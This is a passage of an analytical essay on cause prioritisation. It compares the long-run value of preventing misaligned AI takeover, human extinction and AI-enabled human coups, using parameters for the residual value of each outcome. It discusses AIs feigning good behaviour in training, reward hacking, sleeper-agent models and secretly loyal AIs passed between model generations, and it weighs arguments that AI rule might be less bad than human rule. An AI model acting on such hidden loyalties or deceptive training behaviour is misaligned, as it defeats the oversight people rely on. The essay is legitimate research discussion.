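The same problem affects a distinction in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. An action's "existential impact" is the value it adds by making existential catastrophe less likely, and its "trajectory impact" is the value it adds by improving the futures that avoid one. Suppose an alignment project halves the takeover risk in the example, from 20% to 10%. The project adds 0.005 whether takeovers always leave 0.05 or half of them leave 0 and half leave 0.10. With the near-zero cut-off, all of that value is trajectory impact in the first case and existential impact in the second. A funder who paid only for existential impact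 would support the project only in the second case, although it does equal good in both.

The two gains are safer to compare without using S. In the example, making every human-run future as good as the best feasible one, while leaving the takeover risk at 20%, would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Ending the takeover risk would add 0.2 × 0.10 × (1 − r). The first gain is therefore 36/(1 − r) times the second, which is 36 times when r is 0, 40 times when r is 0.1 and 72 times when r is 0.5. Residual value makes improving human futures look better relative to alignment, but a modest r changes the ratio much less than the disagreement about S and F does.

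This comparison separates futures by whether humans are in control, which MacAskill and Trammell considered and rejected. They find the boundary very blurry, since a government might keep its elections but follow AI advice on every decision. They also point out that the future after humans lose control has a value not close to zero, and that some people should be trying to increase it. The blurry boundary is a real difficulty, but the objection about value applies only to a model that leaves this value out, and including it takes just one more number.

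MacAskill had himself divided futures by who controls them five months earlier. In the online symposium hosted by Tremlett, participants debated whether to prevent extinction or to improve futures where "we" survive, and "we" included any intelligent life from Earth. An AI civilisation therefore counted as survival, and most alignment work counted as improving the future. MacAskill expected this to confuse people, so he listed four aims: making sure there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. Most efforts to prevent a takeover come under the last aim, whatever r is.

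### Which yardstick to use

A takeover can be worth a tiny share of the best feasible future even when r is large. Suppose two people both think an AI-run future would be worth 0.5% of the best feasible one. One expects human futures to reach 50%, so r is 1%. The other expects them to reach only 1%, so r is 50%. Their values of r differ only because the second person expects less from human futures.

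This affects the choice between alignment and other ways of protecting a human future. For the pessimist, replacing one percentage point of extinction risk with shared human control adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Replacing one percentage point of takeover risk adds 0.01 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 0.00005, half as much. For the optimist, the gains are 0.005 and 0.00495, which are almost equal. So anyone who accepts MacAskill's low estimates for human futures has less reason to assume that r is near zero, even if they expect nothing good from AIs.

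However, some reasons for this pessimism also apply to AIs. Human futures might go badly because selfish leaders waste them, which would not make an AI-run future any worse. But they might also go badly because a very good future requires getting many things right. Suppose the value of the future is the product of ten factors, and that humans achieve 80% on each while misaligned AIs achieve 60%. Human futures are then worth about 11% of the maximum, AI-run futures about 0.6%, and r is about 0.06. With twenty factors, human futures fall to about 1.2%, but AI-run futures fall by a much larger proportion, and r drops to about 0.003. In that case, greater pessimism about human futures implies a lower r.

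Measuring value against the best feasible future also means that a discovery unrelated to AI can change whether a takeover counts as survival. Suppose human futures are worth 10% of the best feasible one and a takeover is worth 0.5%. Physicists then discover that the best feasible future is ten times as good as previously thought, but what humans or AIs would achieve stays the same. The two figures fall to 1% and 0.05%. The takeover now counts as non-survival instead of survival, although r is still 5%.

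One commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested a more relative standard. The commenter thought that most harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and that these should count as existential catastrophes. If the alternative to a takeover is shared human control, a takeover meets this standard when r is below 0.1. The takeover in the example would be an existential catastrophe both before and after the discovery, because imagining a better utopia doesn't change how this standard classifies a takeover. The standard still has a sharp boundary, so it could misclassify a project that improves takeovers from r = 0.02 to r = 0.09.

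A small share of the best feasible future's value may still be a great deal. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, warned that measuring futures as fractions of the best one can make a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much seem barren, even though it could hold more joy and freedom than humanity has enjoyed so far. A takeover that falls below the cut-off might also leave billions of happy people, though Moorhouse was not writing about takeovers in particular. The cut-off compares a future with the best feasible one, and someone comparing the same future with the present might judge it very differently.

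Moorhouse also described a disagreement about what counts as good. Some people think a great future must have recognisably human values, and would find one run by AI successors empty even if nothing in it were cruel. Others think a great future would have to be radically different from humanity today. The two views could lead to very different values of r.

### Whether a world that needed saving is worse than average

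In the supplement, MacAskill and Trammell illustrate Trammell's earlier argument about which worlds get saved with a numerical example. They assume the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%.

If we learn that a catastrophe would have happened had we not prevented it, the chance that we are in the badly run world rises to 95%, because that world accounts for 19 of the 20 percentage points of average risk. The expected F is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it seemed when F was 10%. The drop is slightly larger than reported, because well-run worlds survive more often, which makes the average F among surviving worlds 12%.

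If the average human future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, the saved world is worth 0.19 on the scale used for r. The gain from preventing a takeover is then e(0.19 − r). An r of 0.1 would cut this gain by more than half, from 0.19e to 0.09e. When the saved world is average, the same r cuts the gain by only a tenth. If r were above 0.19, preventing the takeover would make the future worse in expectation. But a badly run world might also build AIs with worse values, so takeovers there might have a lower r than most.

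MacAskill and Trammell mention a reason saved worlds might be better than average. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computation. If they could get a lot, AI may become dangerous faster, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same resources. They think the badly-run-world argument is stronger, though they call this debatable.

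Larks, a reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, argued that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also been one of the main sources of human progress, so a world under a single ruler might be safer but worse. MacAskill agreed about the past but doubted that it was a good guide to the future. He thought that competition had favoured liberal societies partly because they were better at science and economic growth, and that societies might no longer differ in these after artificial general intelligence arrives. He also called the badly-run-world argument "a bit of a throwaway argument" that could matter a lot if it were true.

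Ben West objected that his own estimate of the danger depends mostly on technical questions, such as how hard alignment is, which seem to have little to do with how well people would run the future. MacAskill replied that if your work made the difference, alignment cannot have been impossible, but nobody else had done what was needed. He thought such a world was probably in a bad state. This reply is most convincing when the missing work was easy and obvious. If alignment needed a difficult discovery, even a sensible, well-run world might have failed to make it.

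A commenter on the same post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, argued that a good long-run future requires permanently low risk, not just the prevention of one catastrophe. That would take a lot of coordination, which suggests a well-run world, though the commenter admitted that a government could also keep risk low through mass surveillance.

If West is partly right, the effect could be much smaller. Suppose the risk is 16% in the well-run world and 24% in the badly run one, with the same values of F as before. The average risk is still 20%, but if a catastrophe is prevented, the chance that the world is badly run is now only 60%, and the expected F is 8.2% instead of 1.9%. With r at 0.1, the gain from preventing a takeover would be 0.72e rather than 0.09e, an eightfold difference in alignment's value. Nobody has measured how closely takeover risk and bad government go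 together.

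## AI takeover compared with extinction that leaves no successors

If an asteroid killed every human, or an engineered pandemic did so before machines could maintain themselves, nobody would be left to build anything. After a misaligned takeover, the AIs would probably keep running and expanding the world's factories and laboratories, whether or not any people survived. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the two dangers therefore call for different judgements. Someone can regret a permanently empty future just by thinking that some civilisation is better than none, but has to think an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one to consider a takeover bad for the long run.

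People who doubt that anyone can influence the distant future often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent, and treat AI takeover as part of the same exception. But a takeover can leave a civilisation of AIs, and if it is hopeless to predict which of two civilisations would be better, there is no long-run reason to prefer humans to AIs. If that prediction is possible, then according to Forethought's essay there is no strong reason to rule out others, such as whether the future would be better under American or Chinese dominance. A sceptic could answer that human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI-run one, so the difference between human and AI futures is easier to predict. MacAskill replies that human futures probably still vary dramatically in value. That makes it important which human future we get, though it may still be harder to predict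 which would be better.

Some AI disasters could also leave no successors. AIs might learn to design a deadly virus before robots can run mines and chip factories without human help, in which case killing everyone would soon shut down the AIs too. At the symposium Tremlett hosted, however, Moorhouse said he struggled to think of an AI catastrophe that left "only charred ruins".

### How r changes the value of survival

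If a future under shared human control has a value of 1 and a takeover leaves a value of r, then extinction without successors loses 1 and a takeover loses 1 − r. The loss from extinction is therefore 1/(1 − r) times the loss from takeover. At r = 0 they are equally bad for the long run, at r = 0.5 extinction is twice as bad, and at r = 0.9 it is ten times as bad. If r is negative, takeover is worse. For example, at r = −0.5 extinction loses two-thirds as much as takeover.

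However, a world that avoids a deadly pandemic still has to get through the development of advanced AI. Let q be the chance that a world which survives later falls to misaligned AI, and suppose that it otherwise ends up under shared human control. Then:

value of surviving = (1 − q) × 1 + q × r = 1 − q(1 − r)

If q is 30%, survival is worth 0.70 when r = 0, because three in ten surviving worlds later lose all their value. When r = 0.5, those worlds keep half their value, and survival is worth 0.85. The same change in r halves the value of preventing a takeover, from 1 to 0.5. A positive r therefore strengthens the case for preventing extinction, because it makes survival more valuable and a takeover less bad.

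| r | Value of preventing a takeover | Value of preventing extinction (q = 30%) | Extinction relative to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 9.70 |

At r = 0, a percentage point of takeover risk matters more than a percentage point of extinction risk, even though the two outcomes are equally bad. This is because preventing the takeover leads to shared human control, but a world that avoids the pandemic still has a 30% chance of losing it. The two points of risk matter equally when r = q/(1 + q), which is 0.23 at q = 30% and 0.09 at q = 10%.

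The same reasoning corrects the rule that a rival overtakes alignment once r exceeds 1 − 1/k, where k is alignment's lead in cost-effectiveness at r = 0. As r rises from zero, the value of preventing a takeover shrinks by a factor of 1 − r, while the value of preventing extinction grows from 1 − q to 1 − q(1 − r). Preventing extinction therefore overtakes alignment when:

r > 1 − 1/[q + k(1 − q)]

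With q at 30%, a twofold lead for alignment disappears at r = 0.41 instead of 0.5, and a tenfold lead disappears at 0.86 instead of 0.9. The second effect therefore matters, but overturning a large lead still requires a large r.

The comparison also depends on how large each risk is. In the Tremlett symposium, Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return, at which humans and most other mammals die and no technologically capable species ever evolves again, at roughly 1% to 5%. Suppose the chance of extinction without successors is 1%, and the chance of an AI takeover if that extinction doesn't happen is 20%. Eliminating the extinction risk would then do more good than eliminating the takeover risk only if r were above 0.95. With a 5% chance of extinction, r would have to be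 above 0.75.

The low estimates rest mostly on how hard it is to kill everyone. A participant in the written debate accompanying the symposium put the chance at around 1% this century. Vertebrates with complex minds have survived every mass extinction since they came onto land more than 350 million years ago, people live in almost every climate, and even those who commit genocide want to survive. Another participant replied that people may soon invent weapons that could kill everyone, and that nobody knows whether defences will keep up. The long record of survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because no past mass extinction involved such weapons.

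### Civilisations that might replace us

If humans died out, another civilisation might eventually take our place. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop intelligence, culture and advanced technology in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, or if all life on Earth died, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the universe.

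With both chances at 50%, the probability that someone replaces us is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If the replacements would on average be as good as a civilisation descended from humans, preventing extinction is worth a quarter of what it would be if no one replaced us. Forethought's essay gives "75% lower" as an example of how large this discount might be.

The discount may depend on what kills us. An engineered virus might spare apes and monkeys, whereas an asteroid or a war that ruined the climate might kill them too. MacAskill notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If only aliens could replace us after an asteroid, preventing one would be worth 0.5, twice as much as preventing a pandemic after which either aliens or other animals could replace us. But Mogensen doubted that other animals would develop a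 technological culture, because evolution does not seem to produce one reliably. If he is right, only aliens could replace us after a pandemic as well. He also suggested that an engineered pandemic may be the main way in which intelligent life from Earth could die out.

When replacement is likely, the value of survival is a small difference between two large quantities, so it depends heavily on how good the replacements would be. As an example, we can ignore later AI risk and value a surviving human civilisation at 1. With a 75% chance of replacement, preventing extinction is then worth 0.25 if the replacements are as good as us, 0.625 if they are half as good, and nothing if they are a third better.

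Maxime Riché developed the idea in a series of forum posts about space-faring civilisations in early 2025. He estimated that other civilisations would eventually recover at least 84% of the resources that humanity would otherwise have used, and he guessed that they would get about 90% as much value from each unit. Multiplying the two figures lowers the long-run value of preventing nuclear and biological extinction by about 75%, close to the discount in MacAskill's example. Riché concluded that improving a space-faring civilisation from Earth becomes a higher priority than making sure one exists. In one version of his model, alignment has an even chance of success and misaligned AIs create nothing of value. Allowing for other civilisations then lowers the value of preventing nuclear and biological extinction from 56% to 14% of the value of the best AI safety work.

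The 84% depends on a disputed view about decisions. Riché assumed that your choice also determines what exact copies of you choose elsewhere in the universe. Someone who accepts this should give extra weight to universes with many such copies, and those universes probably contain many other civilisations. In the Tremlett symposium, Riché said his claim about resources might be "pretty incorrect" for people who count only what their own choice causes. They could still accept a discount, but they would need another reason to expect so many other civilisations.

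Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, raised a different objection to the claim that other civilisations would be about as good as ours. He said that he could influence what humans do with the future but not what aliens do. Riché answered that he was comparing how good the civilisations would be on average, not how much control anyone has over them. MacAskill thought it hard to maintain both that our civilisation is exactly average and that our actions could make its future much better or worse. He asked whether, if we could raise the value of our future, we should compare aliens with our civilisation before or after the improvement.

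This objection affects the size of the discount. If a civilisation worth 1 has a 75% chance of replacing humanity after extinction, improving the expected human future by 20%, from 1 to 1.2, raises the value of preventing extinction by 80%, from 0.25 to 0.45. Someone optimistic about improving the human future therefore has more reason to prevent extinction. MacAskill still took the argument seriously, though he thought it would cut the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. Riché broadly agreed, except if intelligent life turns out to be much more common than he estimated.

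### An AI civilisation might keep the others out

MacAskill notes that AIs which killed humanity would plausibly also stop aliens from settling our region in humanity's place. He thinks it more likely than not that star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, partly because an attacker would have to cross many light years and the defender could probably see it coming. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power ruling Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. But AIs that had been spreading for most of that time could already hold the nearby galaxies when the aliens arrived.

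Extinction might therefore leave room for a good civilisation that a takeover would shut out. Greenblatt raised a hypothetical case of this kind when Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited questions about the debate. In it, misaligned AIs take over but keep most people alive, and some good things happen through trade with distant civilisations. The takeover is still worse for the long run than the destruction of all life on Earth, because aliens would otherwise have had about a 50% chance of settling most of the region, and they share far more of our preferences than the AIs do.

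Suppose that after extinction there is a 75% chance of a replacement civilisation that is as good as a surviving human one and has the same 30% risk of a later takeover. Suppose also that AIs that take over prevent any other civilisation from replacing them. At r = 0.5, survival is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so extinction leaves an expected value of 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.64, compared with 0.5 after a takeover.

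| At r = 0.5 | No replacement | 75% chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from removing one percentage point of extinction risk | 0.0085 | 0.0021 |
| Gain from removing one percentage point of takeover risk | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

Replacement reverses the order by raising the value of r above which preventing extinction is worth more than preventing a takeover, from 0.23 to about 0.77. Someone who expects aliens or another species to do at least as well as we would could therefore expect a fairly good AI-run future and still care more about preventing a takeover than about preventing extinction.

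These numbers assume that the AIs expand. Some AIs might care only about events on Earth, or might break down after killing everyone. Because r is the expected value of everything that follows a takeover, it should include the value of whatever aliens build in those cases. If 10% of takeovers left the region open to aliens, who then had a 50% chance of building something as good as shared human control, that would add 0.05 to r.

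John asked Riché whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting another civilisation take our place. Riché said it would not, and called releasing one "strongly negative". Aliens that could spread through space would face their own alignment problem, and some would solve it, whereas misaligned AIs come only from civilisations that failed to. This is a good reason to expect more value from aliens on average, but it does not show that misaligned AIs are worthless. AIs trained on human writing might share more of our values than aliens do, and if so r could be higher than the value of an alien civilisation.

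### The Existential Choices debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, debated whether extra effort should go to reducing the chance of "our" extinction or to increasing the value of futures in which we survive (Tremlett 2025, *Discussion Thread*). They voted on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Best of*, a post written after the debate, shows the final vote, but the vote is hard to interpret because people were answering different questions.

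As MacAskill had expected, the footnote that counted an AI civilisation as survival caused the trouble. William Kiely said that it completely changed the meaning of the question, so he ignored it and voted "fairly strongly agree". Other voters followed the footnote, so two people with identical views about AI could vote on opposite sides.

Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a world of conscious, morally valuable AIs would count as survival and a world of unconscious ones as extinction. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about morality would then disagree about what counted as extinction, and asked how to classify an AI civilisation in which one small part had some value. Such a civilisation doesn't fit well into a yes-or-no category, but it can be assigned a small positive value of r.

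The same disagreement appeared in the symposium. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought AIs were unlikely to be conscious or to matter morally, so he regarded a takeover as extinction. He put the chance of misaligned AI wiping out the living world this century at about 90% unless governments stop its development. MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that there would be many conscious AIs if AI took over. Colbourn pointed out that AIs do not share our biology or evolutionary history. Moorhouse replied that octopuses seem conscious although their last common ancestor with us was a simple worm. He argued that either consciousness evolved more than once or a very simple nervous system is enough for it. That weakens the argument from shared ancestry, but octopuses, unlike AIs, are still animals. Even if AIs were conscious, their civilisation could be miserable.

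Cotton-Barratt thought the danger from AI was almost entirely to the value of futures in which intelligent life from Earth survives, "even if all the humans die". He thought that a noticeable minority of AI catastrophes would kill all humans, and that many of those would still leave an AI civilisation. He expected the extinction of intelligent life to come mostly from future war, but still thought AI risk deserved the most attention and war deserved some. On his view, alignment can keep its priority even if its purpose is to improve the future rather than prevent extinction.

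One forum user, jackva, thought that the debate had little practical use, because few projects clearly help with one aim and not the other, and that it risked alienating potential allies. Much work on AI policy does serve both aims. But the long-run value of a vaccine laboratory depends on r very differently from that of an alignment team, so a funder choosing between them has to consider r.

### What this implies for work on pandemics and war

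The comparison so far concerns disasters that kill everyone, but most pandemics and wars would leave survivors. Peter Wildeford argued in the debate thread that human extinction is very hard to bring about, and that much practical work on catastrophic risks covers many lesser disasters. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, its long-run effect would depend on what the survivors did next. OscarD, a participant in the symposium, guessed that the effect on future values might be roughly neutral on average. Such a pandemic might bring down liberal democracies, or it might frighten countries into cooperating to stop the next one.

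A higher r makes preventing extinction more valuable, but it can make preventing disasters that raise the risk of AI takeover less valuable. For example, a war might have a 2% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raise the chance of a later AI takeover from 30% to 40%, perhaps because the survivors trust one another less. Ignoring replacement civilisations, preventing this war at r = 0 is worth 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014 for the extinction it avoids and 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 for the takeovers it avoids, or 0.112 in total. At r = 0.5, the first part rises to 0.017, but the second halves to 0.049 and the total falls to 0.066. Most of the value of preventing this war comes from avoiding AI takeovers, so it falls as r rises, as does the value of alignment.

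For pandemics, the two arguments can conflict. A positive r favours projects that prevent the very worst pandemics, such as limits on research that could produce a virus able to kill everyone. But the chance that another intelligent species would replace humanity reduces the long-run value of these projects, perhaps by three-quarters. If r is 0.1 and replacement is 75% likely, this reduction is far larger than the boost from r. A funder who thinks aliens or intelligent apes are unlikely to replace humanity can mostly ignore the reduction, but should then also drop the argument that a takeover is worse because it would prevent them from doing so.

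Other people may also pay for this work. MacAskill pointed out that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, cutting the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points is worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. He did not expect governments to spend that much, but thought demand would grow as the dangers became more obvious. Christopher Clay and Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for small safety decisions could support this conclusion. If demand does grow, private donations to pandemic prevention may eventually make less difference than they do now.

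These long-run arguments do not change what a disaster would do to people alive today. If Greenblatt is right that a takeover would kill about half of them, a percentage point of extinction risk adds about twice as many expected deaths among them as a percentage point of takeover risk, whatever the value of r.

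## AI takeover compared with a takeover by people

A human dictator would at least have human tastes, which is a reason to expect a better future after a human takeover than after an AI takeover (h > r). Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, questioned this in January 2025 in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, which makes four main claims: AIs will live up to human moral standards better than people do, seizing power is a sign of bad character in people as well as in AIs, people are more prone to cruelty and revenge, and AIs would make fewer disastrous mistakes. Davidson wrote that he was "honestly leaning towards" thinking AI takeover less bad. If he is right, r is greater than h, and preventing a human takeover is worth more than preventing an AI takeover.

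### How AIs and people come by their values

Davidson is optimistic about AIs because of how developers reward and monitor them. People descend from ancestors who often gained by being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and they still gain that way during their own lives, though culture punishes it more than it used to. Models first learn to predict text, including plenty by malicious writers, but Davidson thinks the rewards they receive later in training explain why current models are more patient and selfless than most people, and he expects the difference to last. He leaves "a big question mark" over superhuman AIs because developers might accidentally reward them for making poor work look good.

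Several readers thought that the good behaviour of current models shows little about what later ones will want, because a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, expecting developers to change it otherwise. An AI that wanted only paperclips would earn the same rewards as one that wanted people to be happy, so training could not favour the second. Another reader described Claude, Anthropic's model, as a character played by an underlying system that can also play villains. Someone else answered that anyone who keeps up a role in every relevant situation has become that character. But nobody has observed an AI in the situation that matters here, where it has just taken over the world and gains nothing more by pleasing people.

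The comparison with people may also make AIs look better than they are, because AIs face fewer temptations. One participant had seen tests of models in simulated economic games, and guessed that Claude was more generous than a typical Western person while most other models were about the same or slightly worse. But the money in these games was imaginary, so the models lost nothing by giving it away.

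Some indirect evidence supports Davidson's view that developers can teach good values. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) report in *The importance of AI character* that alignment researchers have told them that training a model to have a good character also improved its behaviour more generally. If so, models apply what they learn beyond the cases they were trained on. But this evidence is second-hand, and it does not distinguish a model that is kind from one that has learned when to appear kind.

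Davidson's own doubts are mostly about the growing share of training that uses automatically scored tasks. He expects that share to vary by industry. An AI counsellor or teacher would get a lot of practice in being considerate, but an AI that does engineering, logistics or research might get only a little. This would lower r if the AIs that take over are the ones that do AI research, which have the best opportunity to tamper with later models. As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests that developers train an AI programmer in a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and sometimes check whether it treated them honestly and well. He is unsure whether a last round of kindness training would be enough if nearly all the earlier training was automated.

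An AI's values might also change as it learned more about the world. Davidson points out that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and that scientific and intellectual progress changed their descendants' minds. He considers this a weak argument against AIs, because the values of humans who stayed in control could change in the same way.

### What a seizure of power reveals

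The comparison should be between the AIs and the people that would actually take over, and both are probably worse than average for their kind. Davidson thinks this counts more heavily against AIs, because their values are harder to predict. Most people like friendship, games and pleasure, while a future AI might be kinder than anyone alive or might care only about something worthless. If only the worst of each group seize power, this wider range means that AIs may do more damage than people, even if they are better on average.

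For example, suppose that 80% of possible AIs would make the future worth 0.8 and the other 20% would make it worthless. Half of all people would make it worth 0.6, and the other half 0.3. The average is 0.64 for AIs and 0.45 for people. But if only the worse kind of AI or person ever seizes power, the future is worth 0 after an AI takeover and 0.3 after a human one.

That example assumes that good goals always stop an agent from seizing power, but Davidson regards a takeover as stronger evidence of lawlessness than of bad goals. If we keep the same AIs and people but assume that the worse kind of mind is four times as likely as the better kind to seize power, the order reverses, with an AI takeover worth 0.4 and a human takeover 0.36. Which takeover is worth more therefore depends on how strongly lawlessness and bad goals are correlated, and the correlation may be stronger in people than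 in AIs.

Davidson suspects that people who would seize power for themselves tend to have "dark triad" traits: narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy. Selection for these traits might be weaker in a takeover that relies on AI, since the head of an AI company might need technical foresight more than a talent for intimidating rivals. He also notes that such people often behave badly because it is useful to them, and a ruler with secure power and enormous wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone.

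A ruler who needs nobody could also be more dangerous. One reader argued that past conquerors were sometimes kind for practical reasons, as when Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed its cooperation. A dictator who could replace everyone with AIs would not have that reason to keep people alive. Another reader answered that once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves other people, such as being loved or feared, and a ruler can't get that if everyone is dead. The first reader expected AIs to be equally satisfying company. No past ruler has had this much power, so there is no historical case that would settle the question.

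The readers also disagreed about what would happen in places the ruler would never visit, which may matter more for h than how he treats his subjects. One thought that most of the universe would be fairly good under a human dictator, because power-hungry people rarely care much about what happens in other galaxies. Another replied that a dictator who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send out machines to gather all the matter they could reach and store it for his own use. Someone who adds up welfare across the whole future could put h close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, regardless of how the dictator treated the people around him.

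### Cruelty and mistakes

Davidson thinks people are more likely than AIs to do evil things out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange goals would probably hold no grudges, and making people suffer rarely helps achieve other goals. Even a small chance of extreme cruelty could lower h considerably. If 2% of human takeovers led to futures worth −10, they would contribute −0.2 to h. But AIs that were almost aligned could also cause a great deal of suffering, so this premise favours AIs only if such near misses are rarer or milder than human cruelty.

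The remaining premise is about competence. A civilisation that controls the future may face problems with no precedent. Rivals might make threats they have bound themselves to carry out, or a new technology might make it easy for anyone to destroy the world. Davidson expects an AI able to take over to be smart enough to avoid huge errors, and calls the difference "a very big deal". But he also says that a human who followed AI advice could handle these problems equally well, and a person who had taken over the world with AI would have very good advisers. Human incompetence is therefore a serious danger only if rulers ignore advice or choose advisers that flatter them. Competence also has no value by itself, since an AI that wants to fill space with something worthless will do so more thoroughly if it makes no mistakes.

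One reader noticed that people were treating "might" in the title as "will", and still thought after reading the arguments that human takeover was better in expectation, with significant uncertainty. That is a reasonable reading. Davidson's argument depends mostly on the claim about how training shapes AIs, which is also where future AIs could differ most from current ones. The argument gives good reason not to assume that h is far above r, but much weaker reason to believe that h is below r.

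### How a few people could seize power

In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Davidson explained how coups succeed without AI, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they join the side they expect to win. If plotters with a tenth of the army capture the radio stations and announce that the generals support them, the rest of the army may go along because nobody dares to object first. But the plotters still need other people to keep the country running. Davidson said that in one case in Ghana, military rulers eventually gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed.

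Advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three risk factors in a report that Davidson announced in his April 2025 post *AI-enabled coups*. First, AIs that are openly loyal to one person could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. Second, AIs could be secretly loyal. For example, a chief executive could tell a company's AIs to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later generations, including those used by the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AIs and use millions of them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer systems.

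Davidson told Filan that open loyalty might be enough for a coup. During a tense rivalry with China, an American president could insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, as military equipment always has, and punish anyone who objected. This would not require a brilliant strategy, and not every robot would have to be loyal. The coup could succeed if 10% of the robots secretly obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

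A coup in one country is not yet a human takeover in the sense h measures, because it might not give anyone lasting control of the future. Davidson thinks that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, objected that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both fell. Hadshar replied that rivals conquered the first and outcompeted the second, and that a single world power would have no rivals. Even several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves, if the technology allows it. Hadshar also described a slower route without a coup, in which elections continue but biased AI systems help select the candidates, most people live on state payments, and a small group of oligarchs decides everything important.

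The calculation should therefore include the chance that control lasts. If a coup in the leading country had a 30% chance of turning into permanent control of the world, and h were 0.3, preventing it would have a long-run value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It would also spare the country a dictatorship.

### Stakes, likelihood and neglect

Let shared human control have a value of 1, a human takeover a value of h, and an AI takeover a value of r. Replacing a human takeover with shared human control then gains 1 − h, and replacing an AI takeover with it gains 1 − r. With h = 0.9 and r = 0, the gains are 0.1 and 1, so preventing the AI takeover is worth more. With h = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the gains are 0.7 and 0.5, so preventing the human takeover is worth more.

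In April 2025 Davidson called coups "comparable in importance" to AI takeover but much more neglected. He said that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, its neglect would still make a strong case for working on it. By August he ranked coups "maybe second" in importance, behind AI takeover, but after accounting for neglect he favored putting extra effort into coups. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also counts the problem among the world's most pressing, though AI takeover comes first in its ranking.

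Whether neglect can make up for a tenfold difference in badness depends on the other numbers. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a problem removes a fixed fraction of its risk. An extra dollar then does more good where the risk is larger and where less money has already gone. The value of a dollar spent on coups, relative to a dollar spent on alignment, is:

[P(human takeover) × (1 − h)] ÷ [P(misaligned takeover) × (1 − r)] × (alignment spending ÷ coup spending) × relative tractability

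Relative tractability is the fraction of coup risk removed by doubling spending on coup prevention, divided by the fraction of AI takeover risk removed by doubling spending on alignment. In an illustrative case, human takeover has a 5% chance, AI takeover has a 20% chance, alignment receives 50 times as much spending, and the two problems are equally tractable. If a human takeover leaves 90% of the value (h = 0.9) and an AI takeover leaves none (r = 0), a dollar spent on preventing coups does 1.25 times as much good as a dollar spent on alignment. If coups are half as tractable, it does 0.625 times as much. Davidson's claim can therefore be true, but it requires a very large gap in spending, and he gives no figure for the gap.

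If r were 0.5 instead of 0, with h still at 0.9, the 1.25 would double to 2.5. Learning more about r can therefore change this comparison for people who estimate h and r separately, but not for someone who still judges human takeover to be a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because that judgement fixes the ratio of 1 − h to 1 − r.

Davidson thinks coups are fairly likely because many people want more power, and those who run AI companies and governments will have both the AIs and the opportunity. He contrasted this with the risk of terrorists using AI to make a virus, since few people want everyone dead and nearly everyone with power wants the defences against such an attack to work. He told Filan that he had not thought about this comparison in depth.

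### When a human takeover forestalls an AI takeover

These calculations assume that preventing a human takeover always leads to shared human control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objected that a dictator might end the race to build ever more powerful AI, and with it most of the danger of AI takeover. If a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, stopping the dictator could be a mistake. The commenter thought this would be true for anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10%, assuming that a human takeover would displace AI takeover and good outcomes in proportion to their chances.

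Let q now stand for the fraction of averted human takeovers that end in an AI takeover instead, and suppose the rest end in shared human control. The gain from averting a human takeover is then:

gain = (1 − q) + qr − h

This is positive when q is below (1 − h)/(1 − r), which is how bad a human takeover is relative to an AI takeover.

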